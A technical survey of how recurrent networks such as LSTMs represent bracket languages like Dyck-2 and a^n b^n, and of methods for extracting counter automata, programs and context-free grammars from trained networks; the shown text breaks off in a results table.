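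### A stack in separate slots

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues avoid fractions by giving each open bracket its own units. They study Dyck-(k,m), the language of correctly nested brackets of k kinds with at most m open at once. They limit the depth because people rarely nest one clause in the middle of another more than three deep. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), which tests transformers on Dyck-(k,m) languages, also gives three as a suitable limit for European languages.

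In their LSTM, the memory cells form m slots, with the bottom of the stack in slot 1. The output gate lets only the top slot through to the hidden state. On `([])`, with three slots:

| Symbol | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Hidden state shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | round | empty | empty | slot 1 |
| `[` | round | square | empty | slot 2 |
| `]` | round | empty | empty | slot 1 |
| `)` | empty | empty | empty | nothing |

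To push, the LSTM sets the candidate value for every slot to the new bracket, and the input gate opens only at the first free slot. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, John Hewitt's blog post about the construction, gives the arithmetic. If the top of the stack is in slot 3, the sum inside the gate for slot 4 includes 1 because the previous slot is the top, 1 because the symbol is an opening bracket, and a bias of −1.5. The total is 0.5, which large weights turn into a gate value of 1. If either condition fails, the total is −0.5 or lower and the gate stays shut. Slot 1 has a different rule and opens only if the stack is empty. To pop, the LSTM sets the candidate value to 0, and the forget gate clears the top slot while keeping those below it.

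The network then gives each possible next symbol a probability, and it allows a symbol if that probability is at least some fixed ε. It allows an opening bracket if slot m is empty, the end of the string if every slot is empty, and a closing bracket only if its partner is in the top slot. The network generates exactly the strings in which it allows every symbol. After `([` it doesn't allow `)`, so it doesn't generate `([)]`.

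With one unit for each kind of bracket in each slot, the LSTM needs mk units. Hewitt and colleagues reduce this to 3m⌈log2 k⌉ − m by storing each kind as a binary code. They add the code's negation because a linear readout could otherwise confuse codes that share 1s. If a slot held 01, the readouts for 01 and 11 would both score 1. With the negations, the slot holds 0110, and the readouts for 01 and 11 become 0110 and 1100, which score 2 and 1. With 100,000 kinds and a depth of 3, the LSTM needs 150 units, whereas a network with a unit for each state of the corresponding DFA would need about 10^20.

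An Elman network can use slots too, but it needs twice as many units. It applies the same recurrent matrix for every symbol, so it can't shift the stack one way for a push and the other way for a pop. It therefore keeps two copies of the space, writes the result of a push in one and of a pop in the other, and uses the input symbol to erase the copy it doesn't need. Hewitt and colleagues also prove that no network can do much better, because it has to distinguish k^m full stacks, which takes at least (m log2 k)/p units if each unit stores p bits.

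With two kinds of bracket and a depth of 10, the LSTM needs 20 units. A DFA for the same language has to distinguish 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 possible stacks, so with the sink it has 2,048 states and 8,192 transitions. The language is regular because of the depth limit, and any network at fixed precision is formally finite-state anyway. But a list of states doesn't show how the stacks are related. In the slots, the stacks for `([` and `[[` have the same content in slot 2 and differ only in slot 1, whereas in the DFA they are two of the 2,048 states. One can test whether a network has learned to use slots by giving it combinations of brackets that it never saw in training. It should handle them if it has, but not if it has learned each state separately.

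Slots also tolerate error better than fractions do, because every stored value is near one of a few fixed levels and saturated gates preserve it without magnifying errors. But the slots use 20 numbers for 10 brackets, while a fractional stack fits 12 brackets into one 32-bit number. Training won't necessarily find slots, however. Lan and colleagues' 2021 method searches over small networks. To let a stack for Dyck-2 evolve, they added units that multiply their inputs and a function that takes remainders after division by 3.

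### Experiments that ask for one closing bracket

Experiments on trained networks seem to disagree sharply about Dyck-2, partly because they set different tasks. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) notes that some papers ask for the next closing bracket, some for any valid completion and some for the shortest one. It considers these differences unimportant for its aim of finding solutions that generalise perfectly, but they matter a great deal for an imperfect network, because some of the tasks have shortcuts.

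Natalia Skachkova and colleagues (2018) gave networks a Dyck word without its last symbol and asked for the missing bracket. Their LSTMs and GRUs were almost perfect. But Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, point out that counters are enough for this task. Only one bracket is left open, so the network can count the unclosed brackets of each kind and choose the kind whose count isn't zero.

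The task doesn't even require a counter. With two kinds of bracket, the missing one is round if the number of round brackets so far, opening and closing together, is odd. In `([()]` there are three, so the answer is `)`. In `[(())` there are four, so the answer is `]`. A DFA with two states can track whether the number is odd for strings of any length. Suzgun and colleagues trained a four-unit LSTM on the same task for their paper on dynamic counting, and it was perfect on the training and test sets within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Its cell states suggested a complex form of counting.

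Sennhauser and Berwick used a harder version of the task, in which the closing bracket could come anywhere in the string. They generated a million strings of 100 symbols with two kinds of bracket, trained an LSTM on half of them and tested it on the rest. The LSTM read everything up to a closing bracket and had to predict that bracket's kind. The error rate was about 1% with 20 units and 0.38% with 50.

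They doubted that the LSTM had learned the nesting rule, for two reasons. The number of units it needed to stay within 5% error grew exponentially with both the distance between the two brackets of a pair and the depth of the nesting between them. With slots, the number of units would grow only in proportion to the depth. The LSTM also generalised poorly to distances and depths left out of the training data, whereas a network that pushed and popped correctly would do equally well on all of them. When they trained a ten-unit LSTM on only every other distance, its error on the missing distances was on average 5.4 times as high as on the others. For depths, the ratio was 5.9. When they left out a random half of the values, or all values above a threshold, it did much worse or did not generalise at all.

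But when they looked inside the LSTM, they found something closer to a stack. They froze a trained 20-unit network and trained a decoder to recover earlier symbols from its state. For the fourth-to-last symbol, the decoder got the kind of bracket wrong less than 1.8% of the time if that bracket was still open, and 33% of the time if it was already closed (guessing would give 50%). The network had therefore learned to keep open brackets and forget closed ones. A similar decoder for depth did badly, with an average error of 1.34 levels even with 50 units. This is only weak evidence against a stack, because the task never requires the network to detect an empty stack. If the next symbol is always a closing bracket, the network needs only the kinds of the open brackets, in order from the top.

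Jean-Philippe Bernardy (2018) also tested whether networks could predict the next closing bracket. Sennhauser and Berwick explain that he tested generalisation by joining training strings together or putting them inside further brackets, so his test strings could contain long stretches of the training data. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the network that generalised well to longer and deeper strings was RUSS, which Bernardy designed with stack-like states, so its success provides little evidence about whether an ordinary LSTM would develop a stack. They also report that the fairly large bidirectional LSTMs that Xiang Yu and colleagues (2019) trained did not generalise well beyond their training data, either at predicting a closing bracket or at producing the shortest sequence that closes all open brackets.

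### Experiments that ask for every possible next symbol

For Dyck-2 and its larger relatives, Suzgun and colleagues used the same strict next-symbol test and the same string lengths as for Dyck-1. These are the median percentages of strings with no mistakes, over ten runs:

| Language | Training strings | Elman: training set | Elman: longer strings | LSTM: training set | LSTM: longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
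| Dyck-2, 4 units | 10,000 | 14.74 | 0.01 | 35.82 | 0.20 |
| Dyck-2, 8 units | 5,000 | 6.41 | 0 | 53.24 | 1.02 |
| Dyck-3 | 5,000 | 11.19 | 0 | 31.55 | 0.02 |
| Dyck-6 | 15,000 | 23.53 | 0 | 37.35 | 0 |

The best eight-unit LSTM scored 4.10% on the longer Dyck-2 strings, while networks with an added stack often reached 100%. The Shuffle-2 experiment is a closer comparison because it changed only the targets. On longer strings, the four-unit LSTMs had a median of 99.35% with the Shuffle-2 targets and 0.20% with the Dyck-2 targets. String length can't explain that difference; the LSTMs didn't keep track of the order of the open brackets.

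With so few units, though, the networks had little room for a stack. Storing two kinds of bracket in slots takes two units per level, so four units can hold a stack of depth 2 and eight units a stack of depth 4. Random strings of 52 or more symbols usually nest deeper than that. A fractional code could store a deeper stack in the same units, but it needs much higher numerical precision.

Bhattamishra and colleagues got very different results on the same task. They trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, first with no limit on depth and then with a limit of 10 in both training and testing:

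| Language | Any depth, 2–50 symbols | Any depth, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 2–50 | Depth up to 10, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5% | 75.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | 97.3% | 54.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

On Dyck-2 strings of 52 to 100 symbols with no depth limit, the LSTMs of Bhattamishra and colleagues scored 75.1%, whereas the eight-unit LSTMs of Suzgun and colleagues had a median of 1.02%. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that they tuned their networks more thoroughly. They tried about 56 settings, with up to 256 units, and the table shows the average of the best five, so it describes what an LSTM can learn under good conditions rather than what a typical run will learn. They also trained for longer, for up to 100 epochs, or a million examples, while the eight-unit networks saw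 5,000 strings three times each, or 15,000 examples.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Bhattamishra and colleagues say networks with only eight units also generalised to new Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols. Slots can't easily explain this, since eight units make only four slots and many of these strings nest more than four deep. These networks may pack several brackets into each unit, perhaps in something like a fractional code, but Bhattamishra and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear.

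### What changes when the depth is limited

Limiting the depth raised the Dyck-2 score on strings of 52 to 100 symbols from 75.1% to 99.6%. Without a limit, longer strings tend to be deeper, so testing on longer strings partly tests depth. To test depth separately, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings with a depth of up to 15 and tested them at depths of 16 to 20, keeping the range of lengths the same. Accuracy fell gradually as depth increased, which would not happen with an unlimited stack.

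They also checked one trained LSTM exhaustively on short strings, starting from the empty string and following every symbol it allowed, up to a length of 10. It generated exactly the 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of length 10 or less. This is unusually direct evidence that the accepted and intended languages agree, but only up to a depth of 5, and a DFA with 63 states and a sink would pass the same check.

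Decoders give mixed evidence that a trained LSTM holds a stack. A small decoder recovered the depth from the LSTM's cell state with 100% accuracy, but a counter would pass that test too. Another ten decoders recovered the bracket at each level of the stack, even on strings of up to 150 symbols. But these decoders were trained together with the LSTM, which rewarded the LSTM for making the stack readable. The result shows that an LSTM can hold a readable stack of depth 10, but not that it develops one when trained only to predict symbols.

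*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) measures which input symbols interact in producing the output of an LSTM trained on Dyck-2. With one choice of baseline (the reference input that the method compares against), the ranking of interactions matched the bracket rules perfectly. The match depended on that choice, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from the network and how much from the method.

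The strongest evidence for something like slots comes from Hewitt and colleagues. They trained LSTMs to predict the next symbol in strings with 2, 8, 32 or 128 kinds of bracket, nested up to 3 or 5 deep, using exactly as many units as their construction needs. The test strings were up to twice as long as the longest training strings but no deeper. At least half of the opening brackets in such data close immediately, which would inflate a simple average, so they measured accuracy separately for each distance between matching brackets and averaged the results. A prediction counted as correct if the right closing bracket got more than 80% of the probability given to closing brackets. After training on 20 million symbols, the error was below 0.0001 in every setting.

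At a depth of 5, the training data covered only some of the possible stacks:

| Kinds of bracket | Units | Possible stacks | Stacks seen in training | Test stacks also seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 63 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 40 | 37,449 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 70 | 34.6 million | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 100 | 34.6 billion | 0.03% | 31% |

With 128 kinds of bracket, 69% of the stacks in the test had not appeared in training, yet the LSTM almost never chose the wrong closing bracket. A network that had learned each state separately could not do this, so the LSTM must store the open brackets in a form that carries over to new combinations, as slots would. Hewitt and colleagues only speculate that their LSTMs perform stack-like operations, and they didn't look inside them for slots. They also didn't test whether the network can detect when the stack is empty or full, which they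 consider easy because a counter is enough.

### What there is to extract

Extraction from a network trained to supply only the last bracket may yield a pair of counters or a two-state DFA. Either could describe the network perfectly without a stack, because the task doesn't need one. The small LSTMs that Suzgun and colleagues trained on Dyck-2 get about half or more of their training strings wrong, so a pushdown automaton for Dyck-2 extracted from one of them would describe the intended language, not the network. Suzgun and colleagues' plots suggest that the four-unit LSTM was using some complex counting strategy, so counters with a few control states are a more likely match.

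A network that handles Dyck-2 up to a fixed depth can be described accurately as either a DFA or a pushdown automaton with a depth limit. With two kinds of bracket and a depth of 10, the DFA has 2,048 states, which an algorithm such as L* could in principle list, but each further level roughly doubles the number. With 128 kinds and a depth of 5, the DFA has 34.6 billion states, too many to write out, while the stack description needs only a push rule and a pop rule for each kind, plus the limit.

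The pushdown automaton becomes inaccurate if the extractor drops the limit, since trained LSTMs get worse beyond the depths they have seen. Where they go wrong could help identify the mechanism. In a fractional stack, one push too many damages the digits for the oldest brackets, so the network should close the newer brackets correctly and fail near the end of the string. In Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM, the newest bracket has no free slot, so the network should already go wrong at the first closing bracket. The position of the first wrong prediction would distinguish the two, but Bhattamishra and colleagues report only the share of strings with no mistakes at each depth.

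## Turning a counting network into a counter automaton

An LSTM with fully saturated gates is already an automaton with whole-number registers, as Merrill points out. Extracting a counter machine from a trained LSTM means working out which such automaton it is closest to. That takes five pieces of information:

| What to recover | For a^n b^n | Where it shows in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of counters | 1 | Cells, or sums of cells, whose range keeps growing as strings get longer |
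| Steps | +1 for a, −1 for b | The change in those cells at each symbol |
| Control states | q_a, q_b and the sink | Whatever else the cells hold |
| Zero tests | None until the string ends | Transitions that depend on whether the count is zero |
| Accepting condition | q_b with the counter at zero | The classifier's verdict for each control state and count |

### Why clustering the states fails

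A common way to extract a finite automaton from a network is to record its state vectors, group nearby vectors into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) applies this method to LSTMs trained on variations of Reber's grammar, a small artificial grammar whose strings a finite automaton can generate. Clustering suits such a network because its state keeps returning to the same few regions of the state space.

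A counting cell takes a new value at every step of a run of a's, so longer strings produce more clusters. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) gives an upper bound on this growth. If a one-counter automaton has |Q| control states and its counter never exceeds ℓ, L*-style tests can separate at most (ℓ+1)|Q| kinds of prefix that can still lead to acceptance. For a^n b^n the exact number is 2ℓ+1, as worked out earlier. Even perfect clustering therefore gives only a DFA that can count as far as the longest string in the sample.

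Using fewer clusters doesn't help. Suppose the extractor clusters the hidden state, which is the tanh of the count, and ignores differences below 0.01. Counts 1 and 2 get their own clusters, but all counts from 3 upwards share one. When the network reads a b from that cluster, it sometimes stays there (going from 4 to 3) and sometimes leaves (going from 3 to 2), so the automaton isn't deterministic. If the extractor keeps only the more common transition, the automaton never leaves the cluster, so it rejects aaabbb.

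### Reading the machine from the cells

The obvious remedy is to take the counters out before clustering. The walk-through below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published procedure. It uses a three-cell LSTM trained on a^n b^n, with the same drift as in the earlier example: its first cell goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. On aabb, followed by an a that breaks the rule, the cells hold:

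| Symbol | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 2 minus 0.1 × cell 1 | Control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | q_a |
| a | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | q_a |
| b | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 | 1 | q_b |
| b | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | q_b |
| a | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 | sink |

The experimenter runs the network on many strings, including near misses and strings with the letters out of order, and then works through these steps:

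1. **Find the counters.** Cell 1 keeps growing on long runs of a's, and each letter changes it by a nearly constant amount. Cell 2 grows too, but only in proportion to cell 1, so there is one counter and not two.
2. **Round the steps.** The steps 0.99 and −0.98 become +1 and −1.
3. **Subtract the counter and cluster the rest.** A linear regression shows that cell 2 contains a tenth of cell 1. Without that part, cells 2 and 3 take only three combinations of values, however long the string is. These are the control states.
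4. **Read off the transitions and zero tests.** For each control state and symbol, the experimenter checks whether the next control state depends on the count being zero. Here it never does. In a network trained on Dyck-1 it would, because a closing bracket at depth zero has to lead to the sink.
5. **Fit the accepting condition.** The classifier accepts only in q_b, and only if cell 1 is between −0.49 and 0.49. After rounding, this means that the counter is zero.
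6. **Compare the machine with the network on longer strings.** The two agree on every string of a's followed by b's with up to 48 a's. They first differ on a^49 b^50, which the network accepts.

Researchers have published versions of several of these steps. Weiss and colleagues found the counting cells in their LSTMs by looking at plots, and Shibata and colleagues found sums of cells that track a count by fitting them to the known nesting depth. But fitting works only if the researcher can already guess what the network counts. Checking that the network uses the count also requires intervening on the cell.

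Real networks are likely to be messier than this example. If the count is spread over several cells, there may be no single cell that changes by a constant amount, and the experimenter has to search for directions in the state space that do. Steps may also depend on the control state. In an LSTM trained on a^n b a^n, each a raises the count before the b and lowers it afterwards, so the average step for a is close to zero and the cell may not look like a counter. The individual changes would still fall into two tight groups, near +1 and −1. The experimenter needs the control states to tell when each group applies, but step 3 finds them only after removing the counters, so it may be necessary to alternate between finding counters and finding control states. Resets need a separate check because they set the count to a constant value, so the size of the change depends on the previous count.

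A leak causes a different problem by making the step size vary with the count. With a forget gate of 0.999, an upward step of 1 at zero shrinks to 0.9 at a count of 100. Fitting a straight line to the change as a function of the current value, instead of averaging the changes, would recover both the step at zero and the leak.

### Turning small recurrent networks into code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates much of this for small recurrent networks, though not for LSTMs. Its method, MIPS, produces a Python program. Each recurrent network consists of two small feed-forward networks, one that updates the hidden state and one that computes an output from it at every step.

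MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that the dimensions affect each other as little as possible, and tries to fit the hidden states to a grid by writing each one as h = Ak + b, where k is a vector of whole numbers and A and b are the same for all states. In one dimension, the grid spacing is the greatest common divisor of the gaps between states. For example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 have gaps of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so the spacing is 1.5 and the states are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. Replacing each hidden state with its k turns the network into a set of lookup tables. MIPS then looks for a formula that fits each table, using linear regression if the table is linear and otherwise trying formulas of up to six symbols.

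Trained states never lie exactly on a grid, so MIPS treats small remainders as zero when it computes the common divisor. The tolerance for these remainders could decide which machine comes out. In the drifting LSTM above, dividing 0.99 by 0.98 leaves a remainder of 0.01. With a tolerance above 0.01, the spacing is about 1 and MIPS produces the machine for a^n b^n. With a smaller tolerance, the spacing is 0.01 and MIPS produces the machine with steps of 99 and −98, which makes the same mistakes as the network. Michaud and colleagues try a range of tolerances and keep the grid with the shortest description, which includes both the whole numbers and the remaining errors. In the journal version, they add that the error threshold for accepting a grid made little difference to their results, and that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 gave the same outcome.

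MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that involve turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The 62 tasks include only those that the neural networks learned perfectly, so the 52% success rate is for extraction alone.

None of these tasks needs an unbounded counter, because the lists have a fixed length, and Michaud and colleagues report no tests on longer lists. But some would need one if the lists could be of any length:

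| Task | Hidden dimensions | Solved by MIPS? |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of the numbers so far | 1 | yes |
| Position of a moving body, given the force at each step | 2 | yes |
| How many even numbers there have been | 4 | no |
| Whether 0 or 1 has been more frequent | 1 | no |
| Whether the brackets so far are balanced | 1 | no |

To compute the running total, the extracted program sets a variable to 884, subtracts each number from it and outputs 884 minus the result. The offset and the reversed sign come from the network's own coordinates and cancel out. The loop runs ten times, but with more iterations it would sum a list of any length, because Python's integers have no upper limit. The program therefore contains an unbounded counter, although nobody has shown that the network adds correctly past the tenth number.

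The program for the moving body goes beyond what a real-time counter machine can do. It keeps a running total for the speed and adds that to a second total for the position, so the position can grow with the square of the list's length. Such a machine changes each counter by a bounded amount per symbol, so its counters can't grow that fast.

MIPS recovered running totals, but its failures matter more for a^n b^n. It failed on the bracket task and on all three tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far, where the network has to make a decision based on a count. Michaud and colleagues explain that MIPS assumes the network is a finite-state machine, and that it fails on the frequency tasks because those networks store information in continuous variables. Noise can also cause failure by putting a few wrong whole numbers into a lookup table, so that no simple formula fits. They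 don't say which cause applies to the bracket task. The six-symbol limit may also be too tight for a rule that has to update a depth, test it for zero and remember an earlier mistake.

Proving that an extracted program is correct doesn't prove that the network computes the same function. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to check the extracted program for binary addition on all pairs of ten-bit numbers. The evidence that the network matches this program is still the network's accuracy on test examples.

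A brief literature search found no method that takes an LSTM trained on a counting language and returns a complete counter automaton without human help. The search was too narrow to rule one out, especially from 2024 to 2026. The closest method it found from those years is MIPS.

### Learning the machine from the network's answers

Another approach treats the network as a black box and uses it as the teacher for an algorithm that learns one-counter automata, much as L* learns DFAs. In these automata the counter never goes below zero, and the next control state and the change to the counter can depend on the current control state, the symbol and whether the counter is zero. Because they have only one counter, they cannot recognize a^n b^n c^n.

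L* would need infinitely many states for such a language, but the states follow a pattern. For a^n b^n, a prefix with a count above zero either consists only of a's or has reached the b's, and the transitions between neighbouring counts are the same at every level. Daniel Neider and Christof Löding's algorithm uses this repetition. It learns a DFA that is correct up to some limit on the count, looks for a block of levels that repeats, and turns the block into a counter automaton. If that automaton is wrong, the algorithm raises the limit and tries again. It works for visibly one-counter automata, in which each symbol alone determines how the count changes, so the learner can calculate the count from the string.

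The problem is harder when the step also depends on the control state, as in a^n b a^n. Amr Fahmy and Robert Roos claimed to have solved this case in 1995, but Bruyère and colleagues could neither reconstruct the algorithm nor follow the proofs. The algorithm by Bruyère and colleagues extends Neider and Löding's by adding a counter-value query, which returns the counter's value after a given string. It also uses a partial equivalence query, which checks whether a DFA is correct on all strings for which the counter stays below a limit.

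Waiting for a pattern to repeat can take exponentially long. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) gives an example whose strings consist of n a's, a marker for a prime, n−1 b's and a final a. A string is in the language if the prime divides n. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, a one-counter automaton needs 17 control states to track the remainders, plus a few others, but the pattern repeats only every 210 counts.

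The same three researchers avoid this wait in an earlier paper, *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* (2024). They use a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, to find the smallest DFA consistent with the answers so far, and build the counter automaton from that. The result must match the teacher's automaton in its counter values as well as its language. Their 2025 algorithm, OL*, then removes both the solver and the counter-value queries:

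| Algorithm | Queries besides membership | Proven cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neider and Löding | equivalence, partial equivalence | polynomial in the size of the repeating pattern, which can be exponential in the size of the automaton |
| Bruyère and colleagues | equivalence, partial equivalence, counter value | exponential time and exponentially many queries |
| Mathew and colleagues (2024) | counter value, equivalence with the shortest counterexample | polynomially many queries and calls to the solver |
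| Mathew and colleagues (2025), OL* | equivalence with the shortest counterexample | polynomial time |

OL* runs in polynomial time, but the bounds in its proof are too large to be practical. It begins by learning a DFA that agrees with the target on all strings up to a certain length, and for a target with three control states, the bounds put that length above 10^33 symbols. Bruyère and colleagues implemented their algorithm, and Mathew and colleagues implemented the one from 2024, but neither group tested theirs on neural networks. Both tested on randomly generated automata, and Bruyère and colleagues also tested on a program that checks the format of JSON documents.

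#### Which queries a network can answer

A trained network can answer membership queries, because the experimenter only has to run it on the string. Counter-value queries are harder, since the language alone doesn't determine the answer. After n a's, one correct automaton for a^n b^n has its counter at n, while another has it at n−1 because it records the first a in its control state. Mathew and colleagues (2025) therefore object that these queries require the teacher to have an automaton and not just a language. An experimenter could answer with the rounded value of a counting cell, but would first have to find that cell and its step size, which is much of the work of extracting an automaton from the network's internal states.

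Equivalence queries are the main obstacle. Even when both machines are known one-counter automata with K states, the general check that Mathew and colleagues (2024) cite takes time on the order of K^26. Their own check takes about K^5, but only because it also requires the counter values to match. A network provides no second automaton to compare, so the experimenter has to search for a counterexample. Finding the shortest one means trying all shorter strings first. For the drifting LSTM in the illustration, a^49 b^50 may well be the shortest string on which it differs from the machine for a^n b^n, and there are more than 10^29 shorter strings of a's and b's.

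A search that favours strings of a's followed by b's would quickly find a^49 b^50, but the learner would then have to reproduce steps of 99 and −98, which is much harder. To do this with a counter that moves by one, an automaton has to store remainders in its control states, which multiplies the number of states by about a hundred. In this example, query learning returns the small machine for a^n b^n only if the search for counterexamples misses the drift.

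## Recovering a grammar from a growing sequence of finite automata

When L* learns from a network trained on a non-regular language, it rarely settles on a final DFA. It keeps proposing larger ones until the experimenter stops it, and the last one is usually taken as the output. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the whole sequence instead. If each DFA grows out of the previous one in the same way, the growth rule is shorter than a description of any of the DFAs and can be rewritten as a context-free grammar. Neider and Löding's algorithm for one-counter automata also uses repetition, but it looks for repeating levels within a single DFA. Comparing successive DFAs also works for Dyck-2.

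The growth is regular partly because of how Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples. If their method finds several candidates at once, it checks them in order of length and returns the shortest genuine one. Weiss (2021), in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, lists the counterexamples this method found for a network trained on balanced parentheses mixed with letters. The list has `))`, then `(())`, then `((()))`, and continues one level deeper each time to a depth of nine. Random sampling found only three counterexamples, the last of which was `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`. A string like that makes the DFA grow in several places at once, which would make the rule much harder to see.

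### Patterns and rules

A pattern is a small DFA with one start state and one exit state. Yellin and Weiss leave out the rejecting sink, so a missing transition means the DFA rejects the string. If the start and exit are the same state, the pattern is circular, and a string can repeat the pattern any number of times. In a non-circular pattern, no path returns to the start or leaves the exit.

Two non-circular patterns can combine in two ways:

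- **Serial composition** merges the exit of one pattern with the start of the next. Combining the patterns for a and b gives a DFA for ab.
- **Circular composition** also merges the exit of the second pattern with the start of the first. Combining the patterns for `(` and `)` gives a loop that accepts ε, `()`, `()()` and so on.

The join state is the state where the first part ends and the second begins. Anything inserted there comes between the two parts, just as nested material comes between an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket.

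A pattern rule set consists of patterns and rules for building DFAs from them. There are three types of rule:

1. Start with a given pattern. If it is circular, the rule can also add it to the start state of an existing DFA.
2. Insert a circular pattern at a join state. A string can then go round the new loop any number of times before it continues.
3. Insert a non-circular pattern at a join state. A string can pass through the new piece once or skip it. To prevent repeats, the rule does not connect the end of the new piece back to the join state. It gives the end its own copies of the transitions that lead from the join state into the second part.

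After an insertion, the new piece can receive insertions at its own join state. A rule can't apply if it would give a state two transitions for the same symbol, because the result must be deterministic. The language of a rule set is the union of the languages of all the DFAs its rules can build with any number of insertions.

### Two worked examples

For a^n b^n, the first three DFAs are as follows. State 0 is the start and state 2 is the only accepting state:

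| DFA | Transitions added | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 on a, 1 to 2 on b | ab |
| Second | 1 to 3 on a, 3 to 4 on b, 4 to 2 on b | ab, aabb |
| Third | 3 to 5 on a, 5 to 6 on b, 6 to 4 on b | ab, aabb, aaabbb |

To find the rule, the algorithm traverses the first and second DFAs in parallel and marks the states they share, which are 0, 1 and 2. States 3 and 4 are new. The new piece starts at state 1, since that is the old state with a new outgoing transition, and ends at state 4, whose transition to state 2 on b copies the one from state 1. The new piece therefore spells ab. It sits in the middle of the original ab, so state 1 must be a join state, and the original pattern must be a serial composition of a and b. The rule is "insert ab at the join state of ab". Comparing the second and third DFAs gives the same rule, this time at state 3.

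Converting to a grammar gives each pattern its own symbol. Here one symbol, P, is enough. The pattern gives P → ab, and the insertion rule gives P → aPb, because the inserted piece goes between a and b. These two rules are the usual grammar for a^n b^n.

Dyck-2 has two circular patterns, one for each kind of bracket, and six rules. Two rules start a DFA, one with each pattern, and the other four insert either pattern at the join state of either pattern. Suppose the first DFA is a loop for round brackets, from state 0 to state 1 and back. Inserting a square-bracket loop at state 1 adds state 2, so `([])` passes through states 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The DFA rejects `([)]` because state 2 has no transition for `)`. Each insertion adds one state, which represents a particular stack of open brackets.

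The resulting grammar for Dyck-2 has 10 non-terminals and 12 productions, which are rules for rewriting the non-terminals. The usual grammar has one non-terminal and four productions: D → ε, D → DD, D → (D) and D → [D]. But the longer form can restrict which brackets go inside which. Yellin and Weiss use this form for a language in which the two kinds must alternate, as in `([([])])`. The main productions for that language are P1 → ( P2 ) and P2 → [ P1 ], and others end the nesting.

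### What the theorems guarantee

Yellin and Weiss call a rule set a minimal generator of a finite sequence of DFAs if it can produce the sequence and has no unnecessary rules or patterns. They prove that a sequence has at most one minimal generator and that their algorithm finds it if it exists. The proof depends on two patterns open to insertion never sharing a join state, so the place where a new piece appears identifies the pattern that contains it. They also prove that the grammar generates the same language as the rule set.

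These guarantees assume that a minimal generator exists, meaning that every DFA follows from the previous one by a single rule. L* does not ensure this. The theorems also concern only the sequence of DFAs. They do not show that the network agrees with the grammar on any string, including strings longer than those the last DFA accepts.

### Dealing with imperfect sequences

Almost every sequence that Yellin and Weiss extracted contained some noise, and they describe getting good sequences as a major obstacle. They deal with three kinds of problem.

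Some new pieces reflect the network's mistakes or quirks of L*. These rarely repeat, so the algorithm counts how often each pattern appears as a new piece and discards those that appear fewer than twice. Without this threshold the results were much worse, and higher thresholds often removed correct patterns.

L* sometimes inserts pieces from several rules in a single step. The algorithm can treat them separately if they don't overlap, but if one is inside another, it may be impossible to tell which contains which. Yellin and Weiss solve one special case, which came up for brackets mixed with neutral letters. L* can add a new pair of brackets with a loop already attached to its middle state, so that the whole piece looks like a single pattern. If L* later inserts something else at that middle state, the algorithm reclassifies the state as a join state and the loop as a separate insertion.

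The first few DFAs are based on very short strings and often have completely the wrong structure. The algorithm therefore works out the starting rules last, by checking which accepted patterns begin at the start state of the final DFA. This misses any starting pattern that L* does not also insert somewhere else.

### Results on fifteen languages

For each of 15 languages, Yellin and Weiss generated 10,000 correct strings and trained a two-layer LSTM with a hidden dimension of 10 to predict the next symbol. L* needs a yes or no for each string, so they set a probability threshold. The network accepts a string if it gives every symbol in the string, and the end-of-string symbol after it, a probability above the threshold. The accepted language therefore depends on the threshold as well as the network.

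They stopped each extraction after 1,000 seconds. Sometimes L* finished before it had reached any long strings, mostly when the patterns were several symbols long. When this happened, they divided the network's state space more finely at the start or sampled strings from the network to look for another counterexample.

| Language (without ε) | DFAs | Patterns found / kept | Fewest / most votes | Grammar |
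|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: a^n b^n | 18 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 16 | correct |
| L2: (a or b)^n (c or d)^n | 16 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 14 | correct |
| L3: (ab or cd)^n (ef or gh)^n | 14 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 4 | wrong |
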